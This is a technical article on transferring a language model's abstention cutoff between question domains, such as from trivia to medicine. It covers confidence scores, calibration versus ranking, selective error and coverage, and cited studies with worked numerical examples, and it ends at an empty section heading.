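# Moving a language model's abstention cutoff from one question domain to another

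## Confidence signals, cutoffs and how they are scored

A large language model answers nearly every question it receives, whether or not the answer is right. In many uses a wrong answer is worse than no answer, because a person or a stronger system can take over the questions the model doesn't answer. Developers therefore have the system compute a confidence score for each answer and abstain when the score is below a fixed number, the cutoff. Researchers call this selective prediction, and the idea goes back to work on character recognition in the 1950s.

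Choosing a cutoff usually takes questions with known answers, and these often differ from the questions users go on to ask. For example, a developer might tune a cutoff on trivia, where labelled questions are plentiful, and then use the system for medical questions. Trivia is then the source domain and medicine the target domain. A model's base accuracy, the share of questions it would get right if it answered all of them, can differ greatly between the two. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) report that Ministral 8B, a small model from Mistral, had a base accuracy of 71.5% on TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, and 23.3% on MedicalQA, a set of open-ended medical questions. They tuned a separate cutoff for each dataset, so they did not test moving one from trivia to medicine. A cutoff moved that way would have to keep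 errors tolerable even though the model gets far fewer questions right.

### Where the scores come from

A black-box signal is a confidence score that uses only the text a model returns. It works with any model, including commercial ones that reveal nothing else. (Some authors use the term more loosely and count the probabilities a model assigns to its words as black-box too.)

The agreement rate is the share of sampled answers to a question that match the most common one. If a model answers the same question ten times and writes "Canberra" seven times, the agreement rate is 0.7. *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) calls the number of matching answers the "plurality index". *Pause and Reflect* (Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general version in which better lines of reasoning can carry more weight in the vote; with equal weights, it reduces to the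 agreement rate. Free-text answers also require a way to decide when two wordings mean the same thing. Phillips and colleagues use a second language model to group ten samples by meaning, then compute the semantic entropy, which measures how widely the samples spread over the groups. All these scores are weak when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. With Qwen3 4B on trivia, many right and many wrong answers had a semantic entropy of exactly zero, so no cutoff on that score can separate them.

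Stated confidence is the probability the model gives when asked how likely its answer is to be correct. Feng and colleagues obtain an answer, then prompt the model for "the probability that your guess is correct". This takes one extra request, whereas measuring agreement takes many samples.

Other models can also judge an answer. In one method from Feng and colleagues, several models comment on the proposed answer and a judge model uses the comments to accept or reject it. In another, other models write alternative answers with supporting passages, and the system abstains if the original model changes its answer in most cases. Neither method has a cutoff to tune, partly because Feng and colleagues suspected that cutoffs from a held-out set would generalise poorly across domains.

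P(True) comes from Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They show the model a question with its own answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and record the probability it gives to "True". This requires token probabilities, which the model assigns to each possible next piece of text, so P(True) is not strictly black-box. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and sat close to 50% for typical answers. A few examples improved it, and showing the model five of its own sampled answers also helped on short-answer tasks. Feng and colleagues ask their models nearly the same question but take the written reply as the decision, which makes the method black-box but gives no graded score.

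### Choosing a cutoff and counting the errors

Feng and colleagues tune their cutoffs on a held-out set, meaning questions with known answers that they keep apart from the test questions. For each candidate value they count the right answers that the system would decline and the wrong answers that it would give. The value with the smallest sum becomes the cutoff. With *s* for the score of an answer and *t* for a candidate value:

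*t\** = the *t* that minimises (number of right answers with *s* < *t*) + (number of wrong answers with *s* ≥ *t*)

They use this rule for token probabilities, stated confidence and agreement. The table below shows the rule applied to a hypothetical set of 100 questions, of which the model gets 60 right.

| Cutoff on agreement rate | Right, given | Wrong, given | Right, declined | Wrong, declined | Sum to minimise | Coverage | Selective error | Confident-error rate |
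|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 54 | 22 | 6 | 18 | 28 | 76% | 29% | 22% |
| 0.7 | 45 | 9 | 15 | 31 | 24 | 54% | 17% | 9% |
| 0.9 | 21 | 4 | 39 | 36 | 43 | 25% | 16% | 4% |

The rule selects 0.7. It treats withholding a right answer as being as bad as giving a wrong one, so in effect the system answers wherever a band of scores holds more right answers than wrong ones. It declines questions scoring between 0.5 and 0.7, where 9 answers are right and 13 are wrong, and answers those between 0.7 and 0.9, where 24 are right and 5 are wrong. Weighting the two equally is debatable in medicine, and the rule does not limit the error rate.

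Phillips and colleagues instead set a maximum error rate, say 20% of the answers given, and take the loosest cutoff that stays within it on the held-out questions. Of the four rows, that is again 0.7. No row meets a 10% limit, so the system would answer nothing. A third option is to fix the share of questions that the system answers, for instance because human reviewers can handle only a limited number of the rest. *SelectiveNet* (2019), a paper on image classifiers, sets such a cutoff at a percentile of the scores on a validation set. This needs no labels, but it controls only the share of questions answered, not the error rate among those answers.

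Coverage is the share of all questions that the system answers, 54% at the cutoff of 0.7. Selective error is the number of wrong answers as a share of the questions answered: 9 of 54, or 17%. The confident-error rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of all questions, including the declined ones: 9 of 100. The two error rates are tied together by coverage, since

selective error = confident-error rate ÷ coverage

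and they drift apart as coverage falls. Moving the cutoff from 0.7 to 0.9 more than halves the confident-error rate, from 9% to 4%, while the selective error hardly moves. Somebody who reads only the 4% may take the system for a very reliable one, yet about one in six of its answers is still wrong.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, point out that selective error applies to a patient whose prediction the system has already accepted. The confident-error rate, which they call generalized risk, is the chance that any incoming case ends in an undetected failure. Gu and colleagues control the confident-error rate with a statistical guarantee. This rate has a flaw, however, because a system that declines every case scores zero.

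The same counts give the pass rates C and W, which are the shares of the model's right and wrong answers whose scores pass the cutoff. At a cutoff of 0.7, C is 45 of 60, or 0.75, and W is 9 of 40, or 0.225. Gu and colleagues prove that abstaining raises accuracy on the answered questions above base accuracy exactly when C is larger than W. Feng and colleagues report "effective reliability", which is right answers given minus wrong answers given, as a share of all questions (0.36 at the same cutoff). They also report "abstain accuracy", the share of questions on which the system was right to answer or right to decline (0.76). Their tuning rule amounts to maximising abstain accuracy on the held-out set.

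### Ranking and calibration

A confidence score can be judged on ranking and calibration. Ranking is how well the score places right answers above wrong ones. Calibration is how closely the score matches the frequency of being right. If a score is well calibrated, about 80% of answers scored 0.8 are correct. Common measures of calibration are the expected calibration error, which averages the gap between score and frequency, and the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). The Brier score also partly reflects ranking.

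Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* that good calibration does not imply good ranking, or the reverse. A model that states 70% confidence on every question and is right on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its score is useless for deciding which questions to decline. A model that states 99% whenever it is right and 98% whenever it is wrong ranks its answers perfectly, but is very poorly calibrated. A cutoff of 98.5% would remove all of its errors, but nobody could guess that number without labelled questions.

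The difference between calibration and ranking matters a great deal when a cutoff moves between domains. Luo and colleagues note that if a score is perfectly calibrated, a cutoff of 0.8 keeps the selective error below 20%. This holds in any domain where the calibration holds. Good ranking doesn't guarantee this, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Knowing When to Quit* by transforming all their scores in three ways, using squares, square roots and an S-shaped curve. Accuracy on the answered questions stayed exactly the same each time, because they set the cutoff as a percentile, which moved with the scores. A cutoff fixed as a number does not move. If the scores in a new domain are the squares of what they would have been in the old one, a cutoff of 0.7 corresponds to an original score of about 0.84, so coverage drops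 even though the ranking is unchanged.

### What the usual metrics leave out

Most papers on abstention report metrics that use either no fixed cutoff or a cutoff that depends on the test questions. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC measures only ranking and does not take base accuracy into account.

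The risk–coverage curve plots selective error against coverage as the cutoff moves from strict to loose. The area under it (AURC, lower is better) is the average of the selective errors among the highest-scoring test question, the top two, and so on through the whole set. Traub and colleagues criticise the AURC for giving too much weight to errors at high confidence, and propose the area under a curve of confident-error rates instead. Their replacement still averages over all cutoffs, although they say that anyone who deploys such a system must choose one.

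"Coverage at 80% accuracy", a main result in Kamath, Jia and Liang's *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020), is formally defined in *ASPEST* (2023) as the largest coverage that any cutoff achieves on the test data while accuracy stays at or above the target. In the invented table it would be 54%. Finding this maximum requires the test labels, which a developer facing a new domain does not have, so the metric describes the best cutoff in hindsight, and a cutoff chosen on another domain may be far from it. Setting a cutoff to reach a fixed coverage requires no labels, but it still requires the test questions. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) states that its cutoffs come from the test data with the labels removed. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) still compares methods by AURC, or adjusts one system's cutoff until its coverage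 matches another's and then compares errors.

These metrics are appropriate for comparing confidence scores, and an arbitrary cutoff would only interfere with that comparison. But a good value on any of them is no evidence that a cutoff chosen on trivia questions will work well on medical ones.

Phillips and colleagues are an exception. They tune the cutoff on one part of a dataset to meet a series of error targets between 5% and 30%, then measure how far the error on another part is from each target. They call this gap the target calibration error. For Ministral 8B with semantic entropy, AUROC was only modestly lower on MedicalQA than on TriviaQA (0.77 versus 0.82), but the average gap was much larger (19.6 percentage points versus 3.6).

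### When the domain stays the same

To judge whether a change of domain made a cutoff fail, we need to know how well cutoffs hold up within a single domain. Davidov and colleagues tested this with a system that estimates, at every step of a written solution, the chance that the final answer will be right, and stops as soon as the estimate falls below the cutoff. They used two models and two sets of mathematics problems, one at grade-school level and one at competition level. They split each test set into random halves, 20 times for each of five training runs, then set the cutoff on one half to reach a chosen abstention rate and measured the rate on the other half. The measured rate differed from the target by less than 1.2 percentage points on average in every combination of model and dataset.

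However, the estimate comes from a small network that reads the model's internal states, so the signal is not black-box. The experiment also matched the share of questions declined, not the share of wrong answers. The share declined is easier to match because it depends only on the distribution of scores, which is the same in two random halves of one dataset apart from sampling noise. The share of wrong answers also depends on which answers are right. Phillips and colleagues missed by a wide margin on MedicalQA even though they tuned and tested within that one dataset. They had only about 150 questions for tuning and another 150 for testing. Few of these pass the cutoff at a strict target, so a handful of wrong answers can shift the result considerably.

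A developer can reduce this kind of sampling noise by labeling more questions from the same domain. The main difficulty in moving a cutoff is the gap between domains, such as trivia and medicine, which remains no matter how many trivia questions the developer labels.

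## Why a cutoff gives different coverage and error in a new domain

At a given cutoff, the base accuracy *p* and the pass rates C and W determine how many questions a system answers and how many of those answers are wrong. When a developer tunes a cutoff on trivia, the result depends on the values of *p*, C and W for trivia, and any of these may be different for medical questions.

### Difficulty and score behaviour

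The model gets a share *p* of all questions right, and a share C of those answers passes the cutoff. It gets the remaining 1 − *p* wrong, and a share W of those passes. Therefore

coverage = *p*C + (1 − *p*)W

confident-error rate = (1 − *p*)W

Selective error is the second quantity divided by the first. It is easier to see what drives it in terms of odds, meaning the number of right answers given for every wrong answer given:

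odds that a given answer is right = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [C / W]

The first factor is the odds before any abstention, and it measures how difficult the questions are for this model. The second describes how the score behaves at the cutoff. This is Bayes' rule, with C/W as the likelihood ratio. Selective error stays the same in a new domain only if the product of the two factors does. The table applies the formulas to 1,000 questions in a hypothetical source domain and three hypothetical targets, all with the same cutoff.

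| Domain | *p* | C | W | Right, given | Wrong, given | Coverage | Selective error | Confident-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 600 | 30 | 63% | 4.8% | 3% |
| Harder target, same pass rates | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 375 | 75 | 45% | 16.7% | 7.5% |
| Harder target, more wrong answers pass | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 375 | 200 | 57.5% | 34.8% | 20% |
| Easier target, low scores | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 90 | 1 | 9.1% | 1.1% | 0.1% |

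In the source domain, the difficulty factor is 4 and the score's separation of right from wrong answers contributes a factor of 5, so 20 right answers pass the cutoff for each wrong one. In the first harder target, the score separates answers as well as before, but the difficulty factor drops to 1, so the odds fall to 5 to 1 and selective error more than triples. If wrong answers also pass more often, the odds fall below 2 to 1. These extra wrong answers also bring coverage closer to the source's than it was in the first target.

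The cutoff fails in the opposite way on the easier target. The system makes almost no errors, but it withholds 810 right answers out of 900. Someone who checked only the error rate would conclude that the cutoff had transferred well.

Raising the cutoff may not restore the original accuracy in a harder domain. To get back to 20 right answers for every wrong one when *p* is 0.5, the new cutoff would have to pass right answers 20 times as often as wrong ones, and there may be no such cutoff. In the earlier hypothetical set of 100 questions, moving the cutoff from 0.7 to 0.9 raised C/W only from 3.3 to 3.5 and more than halved coverage. Raising the cutoff can even lower accuracy when C is larger than W. According to Gu and colleagues, it never does so if wrong answers drop out at a faster rate than right ones at every point along the way.

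### Why the pass rates change

The agreement rate depends on how a model's samples spread over the possible answers. Gu and colleagues prove that when every sample has an equal vote, C and W depend on the model only through this spread. When the model doesn't know the answer, few wrong answers pass if its guesses vary from sample to sample, but many pass if it has picked up a common misconception. Suppose it gives one particular wrong answer to a question with probability 0.4. The chance that at least seven of ten samples contain that answer is about 5%, and it rises to 38% at a probability of 0.6 and 88% at 0.8. A domain full of popular myths could therefore have a far higher W than one full of obscure dates, even for the same model and base accuracy.

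Question format also matters. A model that guesses at random among four options reaches an agreement rate of 0.7 on about 1% of questions, again with ten samples. On yes-or-no questions it reaches 0.7 on 34% of them, because its guesses are split between only two answers. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) suggests that, for a similar reason, a single cutoff on the highest probability the model gives to any option, which is not a black-box signal, may not transfer between tasks with very different numbers of options. A learned score that also takes the number of options into account would be less affected by such differences.

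Difficulty can change while the pass rates stay the same, as in the second row of the table, if the change in difficulty is unrelated to the scores. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, created such a case as a control when comparing English with 16 African languages on translated multiple-choice questions. Discarding right English answers at random lowers accuracy but, apart from sampling noise, leaves the scores of the remaining right and wrong answers distributed as before, so AUROC also stays the same.

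Real questions are rarely hard at random, however. Grimbly used the probability of the chosen option as the signal, which is not black-box, and found an AUROC of 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that English accuracy fell to the African level, the AUROC gap almost disappeared because the model's confidence also ranked its answers to these questions poorly. Across 287 combinations of model and language, accuracy and AUROC lay close to a single curve. This suggests that a harder domain will often lower both, although the comparison is between languages and not subjects. Grimbly also could not fully separate the effect of difficulty from that of language. Most of the gap remained when questions were matched by their difficulty in English, but the models were still less accurate in the African languages at almost every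 difficulty level.

Image classifiers show a similar pattern. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) compared accuracy at each level of coverage with the best that any score could achieve given the same base accuracy. The shortfall grew as they corrupted the images more severely, and moving a cancer-detection task to another hospital system could also widen it. A larger shortfall does not by itself show that C and W changed, because a harder test set contains more errors that the score can rank above correct answers even when C and W stay the same.

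### The accuracy-gain theorem

Gu and colleagues call C − W the separability gap, and call a score separable at a cutoff if the gap is positive. Their main theorem gives the exact benefit of abstaining:

accuracy on answered questions − *p* = *p*(1 − *p*)(C − W) / coverage

The proof takes only a few steps:

1. Right answers that pass make up *p*C of all questions. Accuracy on the answered questions is therefore *p*C divided by coverage, which is *p*C + (1 − *p*)W.
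2. Subtract *p* and put everything over coverage. The numerator becomes *p* × [C − *p*C − (1 − *p*)W].
3. Since C − *p*C equals (1 − *p*)C, the bracket simplifies to (1 − *p*)(C − W).
4. Coverage, *p* and 1 − *p* are all positive, so the gain has the same sign as C − W.

The last step is why abstaining helps only when C is larger than W, as stated earlier. When C equals W, the answered questions are like a random sample of all questions, so the share of right answers among them is still *p*.

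A positive gap does not show that the remaining error is acceptable to users, so a developer who checks only that abstaining "still helps" in a new domain can miss a high error rate. In the source domain of the table, abstaining raises accuracy by 15 percentage points, from 80% to 95%. In the first harder target, it raises accuracy by 33 points, from 50% to 83%. The gain is more than twice as large there, partly because *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when the model is right half the time, but the error rate is still 3.5 times the source's. In the second harder target, the gain is about 15 points, as in the source, but more than a third of the answers given are wrong.

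Gu and colleagues estimate *p*, C and W from 200 labelled questions and use the formula to predict the accuracy at every possible cutoff. The predictions closely followed the accuracy they observed on other questions from the same dataset. With the source's estimates, though, the formula would predict 95% accuracy in every row of the table. The gap was also markedly smaller on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, than on the mathematics problems, whichever of three scores they used to weight the votes. Gu and colleagues state that their guarantee on the confident-error rate does not directly extend to a change of distribution.

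### What unlabelled target questions reveal

Questions from the target domain are often easy to get because users supply them, but correct answers are expensive, particularly in medicine. A developer can measure coverage by running the system on unlabelled questions and counting how many scores pass the cutoff, but measuring selective error requires correct answers to compare against.

Suppose that *p* is 0.5 in the target, C is still 0.75, and W has risen to 0.51. Out of 1,000 questions, the system gives 375 right answers and 255 wrong ones. Coverage is 63%, the same as in the source, because the fall in right answers equals the rise in wrong ones. But selective error has risen from 4.8% to 40%, and an operator who monitored only coverage would miss this increase.

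To get an error rate out of unlabelled questions, the developer has to assume something about how the domains differ. Take the first harder target, where coverage drops from 63% to 45%. One possible assumption is that C and W are the same as in the source. Then

*p* = (coverage − W) / (C − W) = (0.45 − 0.15) / (0.75 − 0.15) = 0.5

and selective error is 16.7%, which is correct. Another assumption, no less natural, is that answers above the cutoff are right as often as they were before, and that the target merely has fewer of them. Selective error would then still be 4.8%. Both assumptions fit the observed coverage perfectly. And the first one, which works here, fails badly in the case with 63% coverage: it gives *p* = 0.8 and an error of 4.8%, when the real figure is 40%.

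Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that even with complete knowledge of the source domain and of the target's inputs, nobody can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in the target without an assumption strong enough to determine how the target's labels depend on its inputs. Their example uses two standard assumptions that resemble the two above. Under label shift, the classes change in frequency but the inputs within each class look the same. Under covariate shift, the inputs change in frequency but each keeps the same label probabilities. In the example, the two assumptions give different error rates for every classifier, even though the unlabelled data are the same.

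Unlabelled data can still be useful. Garg and colleagues also propose estimating target accuracy by finding the cutoff at which coverage equals accuracy in the source, then measuring coverage at that cutoff in the target. The estimate is correct whenever the target has as many right answers below the cutoff as wrong answers above it. Across mostly image datasets, the method was two to four times more accurate than earlier ones. They acknowledge that it must fail for some kinds of shift.

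Also, the method estimates *p*, which does not determine the selective error even when coverage is known. If *p* is 0.5 and coverage is 63%, C and W could be 0.75 and 0.51, which gives the 40% error above. They could also be 1 and 0.26, for an error of 21%, or both 0.63, for an error of 50%.

Looking at the full distribution of scores instead of a single pass rate would not help either. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which systems rank possible diagnoses. Each case has two confidence measures, the score of the top diagnosis and its lead over the runner-up. The two measures are independent, and both are uniform between 0 and 1. In one hypothetical world, the top diagnosis is right exactly when its score is above 0.5. In another, it is right exactly when its lead is above 0.5. The unlabelled scores are identical in the two worlds, and base accuracy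 is 50% in both. Yet a system that answers the half of cases with the highest top scores is always right in the first world and right only half the time in the second. The paper concludes that unlabelled scores cannot show which measure is better. The same example shows that they cannot reveal the error rate of either measure. This result does not apply to methods that read the questions as well as the scores.

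Work on formal guarantees also treats coverage and error differently. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that must answer at least a certain share of target questions while keeping selective error below a limit. Its practical procedure checks coverage with unlabelled target questions and error with labelled source questions. The error check is valid only under covariate shift, and only if no kind of question is more than a fixed number of times as common in the target as in the source. A move from trivia to medicine could easily break the second condition, because some medical questions may have no counterpart in the trivia set.

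### Calibration would limit the error

As Luo and colleagues noted, perfect calibration limits the selective error at a given cutoff. The definition in Rabanser and Papernot, that answers with a score of *s* are right with probability *s* for every value of *s*, shows why. Suppose this holds in the target domain. Every answer that passes a cutoff *t* has a score of at least *t*, so its chance of being wrong is at most 1 − *t*. The same must then be true of the average over all answers given:

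selective error = 1 − (average score of the answers given) ≤ 1 − *t*

If a model is calibrated, a cutoff of 0.8 limits its selective error to at most 20%, but the actual error depends on how far the scores are above the cutoff. It is about 5% if most of those scores are near 0.95, and about 18% if they cluster around 0.82. Error can therefore more than triple from one domain to another while staying within the limit in both. Calibration also doesn't guarantee any minimum coverage. A perfectly calibrated model that never states more than 70% confidence would answer nothing at this cutoff.

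*Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) makes the same connection for systems that stop a model's reasoning once it seems confident enough. According to the paper, if a confidence of *p* truly meant a probability *p* of being right, choosing a cutoff would amount to choosing an error rate (strictly, a maximum error rate). The paper adds that this rarely holds for the signals in use, and that the error a given cutoff produces depends heavily on the signal, the model and the task. Most of the signals it tested are not black-box, but there is no better reason to treat the agreement rate as a probability. Seven matching samples out of ten shows how consistent the model is, and nothing guarantees that such answers are right 70% of the time.

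The score also has to be calibrated within the target domain. Suppose that answers with a score of 0.8 are right 90% of the time in trivia and 70% of the time in medicine. In an equal mix of the two, 80% are right, so the score looks perfectly calibrated at that value, yet the error rate on the medical questions can exceed the 20% limit. Rabanser and Papernot discuss a stricter requirement, multicalibration, which requires a score to be calibrated within many subgroups as well as overall. This would solve the problem for any domain among the subgroups, but a developer who has labels only for trivia cannot check whether it holds for medicine.

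### Good ranking within each domain is not enough

A score can rank answers perfectly in both domains and still be useless with a shared cutoff. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, construct an extreme case for a different purpose. Each domain has a number (1, 2 and so on), and an answer's score is four times that number, plus one if the answer is right. Wrong and right answers therefore score 4 and 5 in domain 1, and 8 and 9 in domain 2, so AUROC is 1 within each domain.

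A developer who tunes on domain 1 would choose a cutoff of 5, which removes every error there. But every answer in domain 2, right or wrong, passes that cutoff, so the system never abstains. A cutoff of 9 works perfectly in domain 2 but blocks every answer in domain 1. Many papers report AUROC separately for each dataset, which would not reveal this problem. Pooling the questions would at least show that something was wrong, because AUROC on an even mixture of the two domains would be 0.75 if base accuracy is 50% in both.

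### Matching the source's coverage

An obvious fix is quantile matching, which moves the cutoff so that the system answers the same share of questions as before. If the old cutoff let through the top 63% of scores in the source domain, the developer sets the new one to let through the top 63% in the target domain. This requires only unlabelled questions from the target domain.

It works perfectly in the example with scores of 4, 5, 8 and 9, provided that base accuracy is the same in both domains. More generally, it restores the source's selective error if *p* is unchanged and the target's scores are a stretched or shifted copy of the source's, for right and wrong answers alike. C and W are then the same at the new cutoff as at the old one. This happens, for example, when each target score is the square of what it would have been in the source.

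If the target is harder, quantile matching moves the cutoff in the wrong direction. In the first harder target, the original cutoff gives 45% coverage, so to reach 63% the developer would have to lower it and let the system answer another 180 questions on which it is less confident. The model gets only 500 of the 1,000 questions right, so at least 130 of its 630 answers would be wrong. Selective error would therefore be at least 20.6%, even if the score ranked every correct answer above every wrong one.

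Jiang and colleagues use this limit as a check that developers can make before comparing confidence scores. Accuracy on the answered questions can never exceed *p* divided by coverage. They applied the check to eight small language models that proposed diagnoses for patients with very rare diseases. None put the right disease first in more than 4.6% of cases. If such a model answers 10% of the cases, at most 46% of its answers can be right, and no recalibration or better confidence score can change that. Larger models got between 16% and 22% of the cases right, so the limit did not rule out a target of 50% accuracy for them.

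An identity in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* gives the exact error, and not only its minimum. With *c* for coverage and *d* for the share of declined questions that the model would have got wrong,

selective error = [(1 − *p*) − (1 − *c*)*d*] / *c*

In the source domain, the model would have answered 170 of the 370 declined questions incorrectly, so *d* is 46%. The system would have to decline 470 questions that the model gets wrong to also give only 30 wrong answers in the harder target, but it declines only 370 questions in total. In the paper, *d* averaged about 85% for semantic entropy over nine combinations of model and dataset. With that value, selective error in the harder target would be about 30%.

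Quantile matching can also discard useful information about which group is riskier, as Movahhedrad and colleagues warn. Lower scores on medical questions may be the only sign the system has that medicine is harder for it, and quantile matching removes that sign. Aligning score distributions did help in their study, which examined 35 uncertainty scores on 11,019 answers from one language model across four tasks. In 66 comparisons, one score had the better AUROC on every task but the worse AUROC on some mixture of them, and aligning each score's distribution across tasks removed all 66 reversals.

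The alternative is to hold the error rate fixed and let coverage fall. This requires labelled target questions, and the fall can be very large. Grimbly calculated the share of questions a model could answer in the African languages if its error rate there had to stay within its error rate on all the English questions. The share was 7.6%, even with the cutoff chosen in hindsight. Recalibrating the scores without changing their order did not raise it.

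## Self-evaluation studies of 2022 that tested other tasks

Two papers from 2022 tested whether the confidence a language model learns on one kind of question carries over to another. Kadavath and colleagues, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained a model on trivia and tested its confidence on arithmetic, missing words, code and word problems. Lin, Hilton and Evans, in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, trained GPT-3 on some kinds of arithmetic questions and tested it on others. Neither team tuned a cutoff on one task and applied it to another, but both measured how ranking and calibration change between tasks, and much of what a moved cutoff would have done can be worked out from those measurements.

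### A trained estimate of whether the model knows the answer

P(IK), short for the probability that "I know", is an estimate of whether a model will answer a question correctly, made before the model writes any answer. Kadavath and colleagues considered two ways of obtaining it. In the first, the model writes its confidence as a percentage in steps of ten. They hoped worked examples would greatly improve this version on new tasks, but set it aside when early experiments showed no major gains. The second, which they kept, adds an output to the network that gives a number between 0 and 1. This requires access to the model itself, so unlike the first version, it is not a black-box signal.

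To make the training data, they sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and checked them. A question with 20 right answers and 10 wrong ones went into the training set 20 times labeled "I know" and 10 times labeled "I don't know". A model that learns this perfectly gives the question a score of 0.67, the share of right answers. They trained the whole network together with the new output, in four sizes up to 52 billion parameters. On held-out trivia questions, the largest model's scores were very well calibrated.

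They then tried the trivia-trained scores on four other tasks:

- arithmetic, from one-digit sums to problems such as 622 × 363 − 596
- LAMBADA, in which the model fills in a missing word in a passage
- writing Python functions, which automatic tests then check
- GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

For comparison they trained a second version on trivia and the first three of these tasks. GSM8K was new to both versions.

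The results are AUROC and Brier scores. The Brier score here is the mean squared error of P(IK), so lower is better. A question counts as known if more than half of its 30 sampled answers are right. A P(IK) of 0.9 has a squared error of 0.01 if the question is known and 0.81 if it is not, and giving every question a P(IK) of 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25.

| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, broader training | Brier, trained on trivia only | Brier, broader training |
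|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K (in neither training set) | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

### What these scores imply for a cutoff

On arithmetic, the trivia-trained score ranked questions even better than it did on trivia, perhaps because the problems range from very easy to nearly impossible. Its Brier score was more than four times that of the broadly trained version, but it ranked questions nearly as well, so most of the difference must come from calibration. A developer with some labelled arithmetic questions could therefore have chosen a new cutoff and got a very useful filter. The trivia cutoff would probably have been too high, because scores outside trivia mostly ran too low, and the system would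 likely have declined many problems it could solve.

Transfer was worse on LAMBADA, where the trivia-trained model gave uniformly low scores, so almost any cutoff that made sense on trivia would have declined nearly every question. The Brier score was 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 0.5. If P(IK) is close to 0 on every question, the Brier score is roughly the share of questions the model knows, so the model must have been able to complete a large part of the passages it scored near 0. Lowering the cutoff would have let the model answer more questions, but with an AUROC of 0.606, the scores would have separated right answers from wrong ones poorly.

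On Python functions, the Brier score was better than on arithmetic even though the ranking was much worse. Brier scores can't be compared between tasks this way because they also depend on how often the model is right. A constant score equal to the base accuracy *p* has a Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 but 0.09 when *p* is 0.1. Kadavath and colleagues give a similar warning about GSM8K, where the model got most questions wrong, so a low score was nearly always appropriate.

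GSM8K is the only row in which the task was still unfamiliar after the broader training. Both ranking and calibration improved, but the direction of the error reversed. The model was mostly underconfident on the word problems after trivia-only training and overconfident after broader training. A cutoff of 0.5, for example, would have been too strict for the first version and too loose for the second. A developer therefore can't rely on a rule such as "scores run low on new tasks, so lower the cutoff a little", because the direction of the error can depend on what else was in the training data.

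Larger models did better on new tasks. On arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python functions, the AUROC of the trivia-trained score generally rose with model size.

### Difficulty or self-knowledge

A score like P(IK) could reflect how hard a question is for any model, or what this particular model knows. To separate the two, Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) for two 12-billion-parameter models with the same design but different pretraining data, then looked at trivia questions that only one of them got right. On questions that only model A answered correctly, A's average P(IK) was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On those that only B answered correctly, B's average was 0.477 and A's was 0.408. Each model had higher scores on the questions it alone got right, but only by about six percentage points. The score seems to depend largely on how hard the question is in general, and an estimate of difficulty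 learned from trivia need not be on the right scale for code.

P(IK) did respond sensibly to helpful material in the prompt, even though it was trained only on bare questions. For an obscure question about a state's rodeo hall of fame, it rose from 18% to 78% when a Wikipedia article containing the answer preceded the question. Average scores on TriviaQA also rose when the prompt included a relevant article, and rose more when the article was short. On GSM8K, correct hints raised the score more than incorrect ones, although incorrect hints partly misled the model. Relevant articles and correct hints make questions easier, so the score moved in the right direction. The paper does not test whether it moved by the right amount, which a fixed cutoff would need.

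### P(True) with a cutoff of 0.5 on every task

Kadavath and colleagues showed a model its own answers and measured P(True), the probability it gave to "True" for each one. They kept only answers with a P(True) above 0.5 on trivia, LAMBADA, arithmetic, GSM8K and HumanEval, a set of programming problems. This is the closest their paper comes to one cutoff for several tasks. For the 52-billion-parameter model, these answers were far more likely to be right than its answers in general.

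The value of 0.5 was not tuned on any task, but in the main version of the method, the prompt contained 20 worked examples of judging an answer, drawn at random from the same test set. Such examples mostly improved the calibration of P(True), not its AUROC. They barely changed the order of the answers but shifted the scores so that 0.5 meant roughly the same thing on each task. Including them therefore amounts to recalibrating on the target domain, though with only 20 labelled questions.

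A second version of the prompt replaced the 20 examples with six fixed ones that the researchers wrote themselves, resembling trivia, arithmetic and fill-in-the-blank questions. P(True) still separated right from wrong answers noticeably, but on arithmetic almost all answers, right or wrong, scored above 0.5. With a cutoff of 0.5, C and W are therefore both close to 1, and a system makes about as many errors as one that never abstains. A higher cutoff could have removed many of the errors, but finding it would have required labelled arithmetic problems. On HumanEval and GSM8K, however, the fixed prompt appeared to work better than the 20 examples, possibly because the answers to these problems are long.

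### One correction for three tests

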